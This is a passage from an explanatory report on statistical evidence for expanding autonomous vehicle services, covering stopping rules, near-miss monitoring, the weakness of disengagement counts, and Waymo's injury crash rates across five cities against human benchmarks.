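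This reply answers the objection that the method ignores the safety case, but it does not show that anyone can justify a P of 0.8 for a car on public roads. Bishop and colleagues consider their method best suited to vehicles with limited tasks in controlled places, and to the early months of a road service. An operator can satisfy both sides by adding cars only when the safety case supports the next stage, and by using the survival bound to limit the size of that stage.

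### When to stop expanding

A single accident proves the car is not fault-free, so in this model it removes all confidence. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on. If the target is one serious accident in 10^8 km, a car that meets it has a 0.1% chance of an accident in its first 100,000 km. A car 100 times worse has a chance of almost 10%. An assessor who began 80% confident that the car met the target, and thought the alternative was a car 100 times worse, would be only 4% confident after an accident in that distance.

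A first accident is weaker evidence that a fleet misses its safety target if it comes after a long record. A fleet that exactly meets the target has a 10% chance of at least one accident in 10 million km, and a 50% chance in 70 million. The operator should therefore decide before launch at what mileage a first accident will no longer stop the expansion automatically, and how to estimate the accident rate after that. Repairing the fault does not restore the earlier confidence. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to learned software may only make its failure rate fluctuate.

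The operator can often detect a wrong operational profile before any accident. In the earlier example of a car that meets pedestrians in daylight, darkness and rain, if darkness stays at 15% of demands, the failure rate meets the requirement of 3 × 10^-5 only while rain makes up less than 14%. If the operator expected 5% rain and the cars are meeting 20%, the calculation that justified the launch no longer holds, and the operator should stop expanding even if every car has performed perfectly. If the cars meet a type of demand missing from the safety case, such as snow, the operator should stop operation in those conditions at once.

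Precursor events, such as near misses, give an earlier warning than accidents because they are more common. The operator has to predict their rate, including any allowance for harder conditions, before entering City B. If the prediction is 20 near misses in the first 100,000 miles, the chance of 30 or more is about 2%, so 30 would be a reasonable point to stop and investigate. The 2% figure assumes that near misses occur independently.

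Fewer precursors than predicted are weaker evidence, because the ratio of precursors to accidents may change. Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes through June 2026, three of which involved serious injury or death. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance, 58 of them that serious. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 crashes would have forecast ten serious ones, which is too high. The forecast would be too low for a car that avoided minor crashes better than serious ones.

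### Why falling disengagements are weak evidence

Companies that test with a driver at the wheel often count disengagements, which occur when the automation hands control to the driver or the driver takes it. Bishop and colleagues class disengagements as a leading indicator, a measure that may suggest how safe a vehicle will be. They think the main difficulty is finding out how such indicators relate to accidents.

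A disengagement rate can fall because the driving became easier. Suppose a car disengages ten times per 10,000 miles downtown and once per 10,000 miles in the suburbs. If the company reduces downtown driving from half of its miles to a tenth, the overall rate falls from 5.5 to 1.9, a drop of 65%, although the car has not changed. The company could correct for this by comparing downtown and suburban rates separately, but it would also have to correct for how readily drivers intervene. A driver who has come to trust the car takes over less often, including sometimes when the car is about to make a mistake.

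The count also combines precautionary takeovers with ones that prevented a collision, and it leaves out dangerous situations in which nobody took over. To separate the two kinds of takeover, analysts would need to simulate what the car would have done without the driver. Once a driverless service opens, nobody is at the wheel to disengage it, so the trend ends when the operator needs evidence about the new stage.

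### Rates in Waymo's later cities

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough mileage to compare driverless crash rates between cities. Its public service opened in Phoenix in 2020 and reached San Francisco two years later and Los Angeles the year after that, while Austin followed on a limited scale in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers. Atlanta is the latest city added to the published comparisons.

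The table covers crashes through June 2026 with any reported injury, regardless of fault. The counts are Waymo's rates multiplied by its mileage, and the intervals are exact Poisson intervals, which Waymo also uses.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 |
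| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 |

Each benchmark comes from police reports and traffic volumes for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways and is weighted by district as before. The correction for unreported crashes assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Kusano and colleagues also matched vehicle types, road types and locations in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles.

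An assessor can test how well earlier results carry over to new areas by forecasting each area's crashes from the areas that opened before it. The assessor can assume either the same crash rate as in the earlier areas or the same percentage reduction in crashes compared with human drivers.

| Area | Forecast from earlier crash rate | Forecast from earlier reduction | Actual crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
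| San Francisco Bay Area | 47 | 160 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 41 | 24 | 58 |
| Austin | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 6 | 10 | 7 |

The crash rate transferred fairly well. The largest error was in Los Angeles, which had 41% more crashes than forecast. A count that high had only about a 2% chance of occurring. The other three results were within the range expected by chance. If all five areas had the same underlying rate, differences as large as those observed would arise about 18% of the time.

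Rates of crashes in which an airbag deployed vary even less across the five areas, from 0.23 to 0.32 per million miles. Los Angeles does not have an unusually high rate of these crashes, so its extra injury crashes may partly reflect how readily people there report minor injuries. Waymo's description of its safety performance as consistent fits its crash rates better than its reductions compared with human drivers, which for injury crashes range from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

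These forecasts use data that nobody had when service opened in the cities. By the end of 2022, the year of the San Francisco launch, Waymo's cars had driven fewer than 900,000 driverless miles in Phoenix. The later record suggests that the transfer was sound, but Waymo must have based it mainly on other evidence.

There is too little data on serious-injury crashes to compare cities. Phoenix had one such crash, San Francisco had two and the other areas had none. The failure-free rule gives Atlanta an upper limit of 0.35 serious-injury crashes per million miles at 95% confidence, which is above its human benchmark of 0.22. Austin's upper limit is 0.14, just below its benchmark of 0.17.

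### Benchmarks, software and missing cities

An independent comparison gives different results for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS calculated the 2021–2024 rates quoted earlier by reading Waymo's crash reports and counting the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. The table adds the mileage, exact Poisson intervals and the rates for human drivers.

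| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 |

San Francisco has the highest human crash rate in Waymo's data and the lowest in the IIHS data. The gap remains for injury crashes alone, with 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's benchmark and 1.28 in the IIHS data. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not correct for unreported crashes. Removing Waymo's correction would lower its figure only to about 4.6, so most of the gap must come from the choice of roads and other differences in method.

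This also affects the earlier finding that human crash rates make a poor environment factor. With the IIHS injury rates, the factor for moving from Phoenix to San Francisco would be 0.9 instead of 3.4, much closer to the ratio of 1.2 in Waymo's crash rates. The IIHS factor is closer mainly because the IIHS rates differ little between cities, so using them is almost the same as assuming no change.

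Waymo's software changed as the service expanded to new cities. Between 2023 and 2024, the rate in the IIHS study fell from 1.53 to 0.96 in Phoenix and from 2.44 to 1.41 in San Francisco. The counts are small enough that chance could explain these falls, but the falls are as large as many of the differences between cities. Waymo combines all software releases in its totals, and newer cities have had only newer releases. Better software could have offset harder roads in Los Angeles or Atlanta, and no one could tell from the published totals. To separate the two effects, an assessor would need to compare the same release in two cities over the same months.

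Reporting rules also changed. From June 2025, operators no longer had to report many of the most trivial incidents to federal regulators, so counts of all reported crashes before and after that date are not comparable. Operators still had to report injury and airbag crashes, so those counts are better for comparing old and new cities.

Agreement between these five areas is also not evidence about snow or freeways, because Waymo says that none of the areas has appreciable snowfall, and its comparison excludes freeways. Waymo's advantage over human drivers also depends on the type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A city with fewer intersection crashes and more rear-end ones would show a smaller overall reduction even if the cars drove equally well there.

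Waymo chose where to open, and it publishes rates only for areas with enough miles for a statistical comparison. Jang found Waymo crashes in federal reports from Miami, Dallas, Houston, Nashville and several other cities not among the five. A test of transfer would be most useful in those cities, because Waymo has had the least time to adapt to them.

Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for the other operators. In January 2026 the American road-safety regulator presented Wiacek's *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, an analysis of 1,493 crashes of vehicles with automated driving engaged. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every reporting company with that of human drivers. This comparison needs no mileage, but it cannot show how often crashes happen. Cruise operated driverless cars in several cities until October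 2023, when it withdrew them after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues classified 32 of its driverless crashes in San Francisco and five in Austin as possibly serious enough for a police report. Without the miles driven in each city, those counts do not show in which city the cars were safer.
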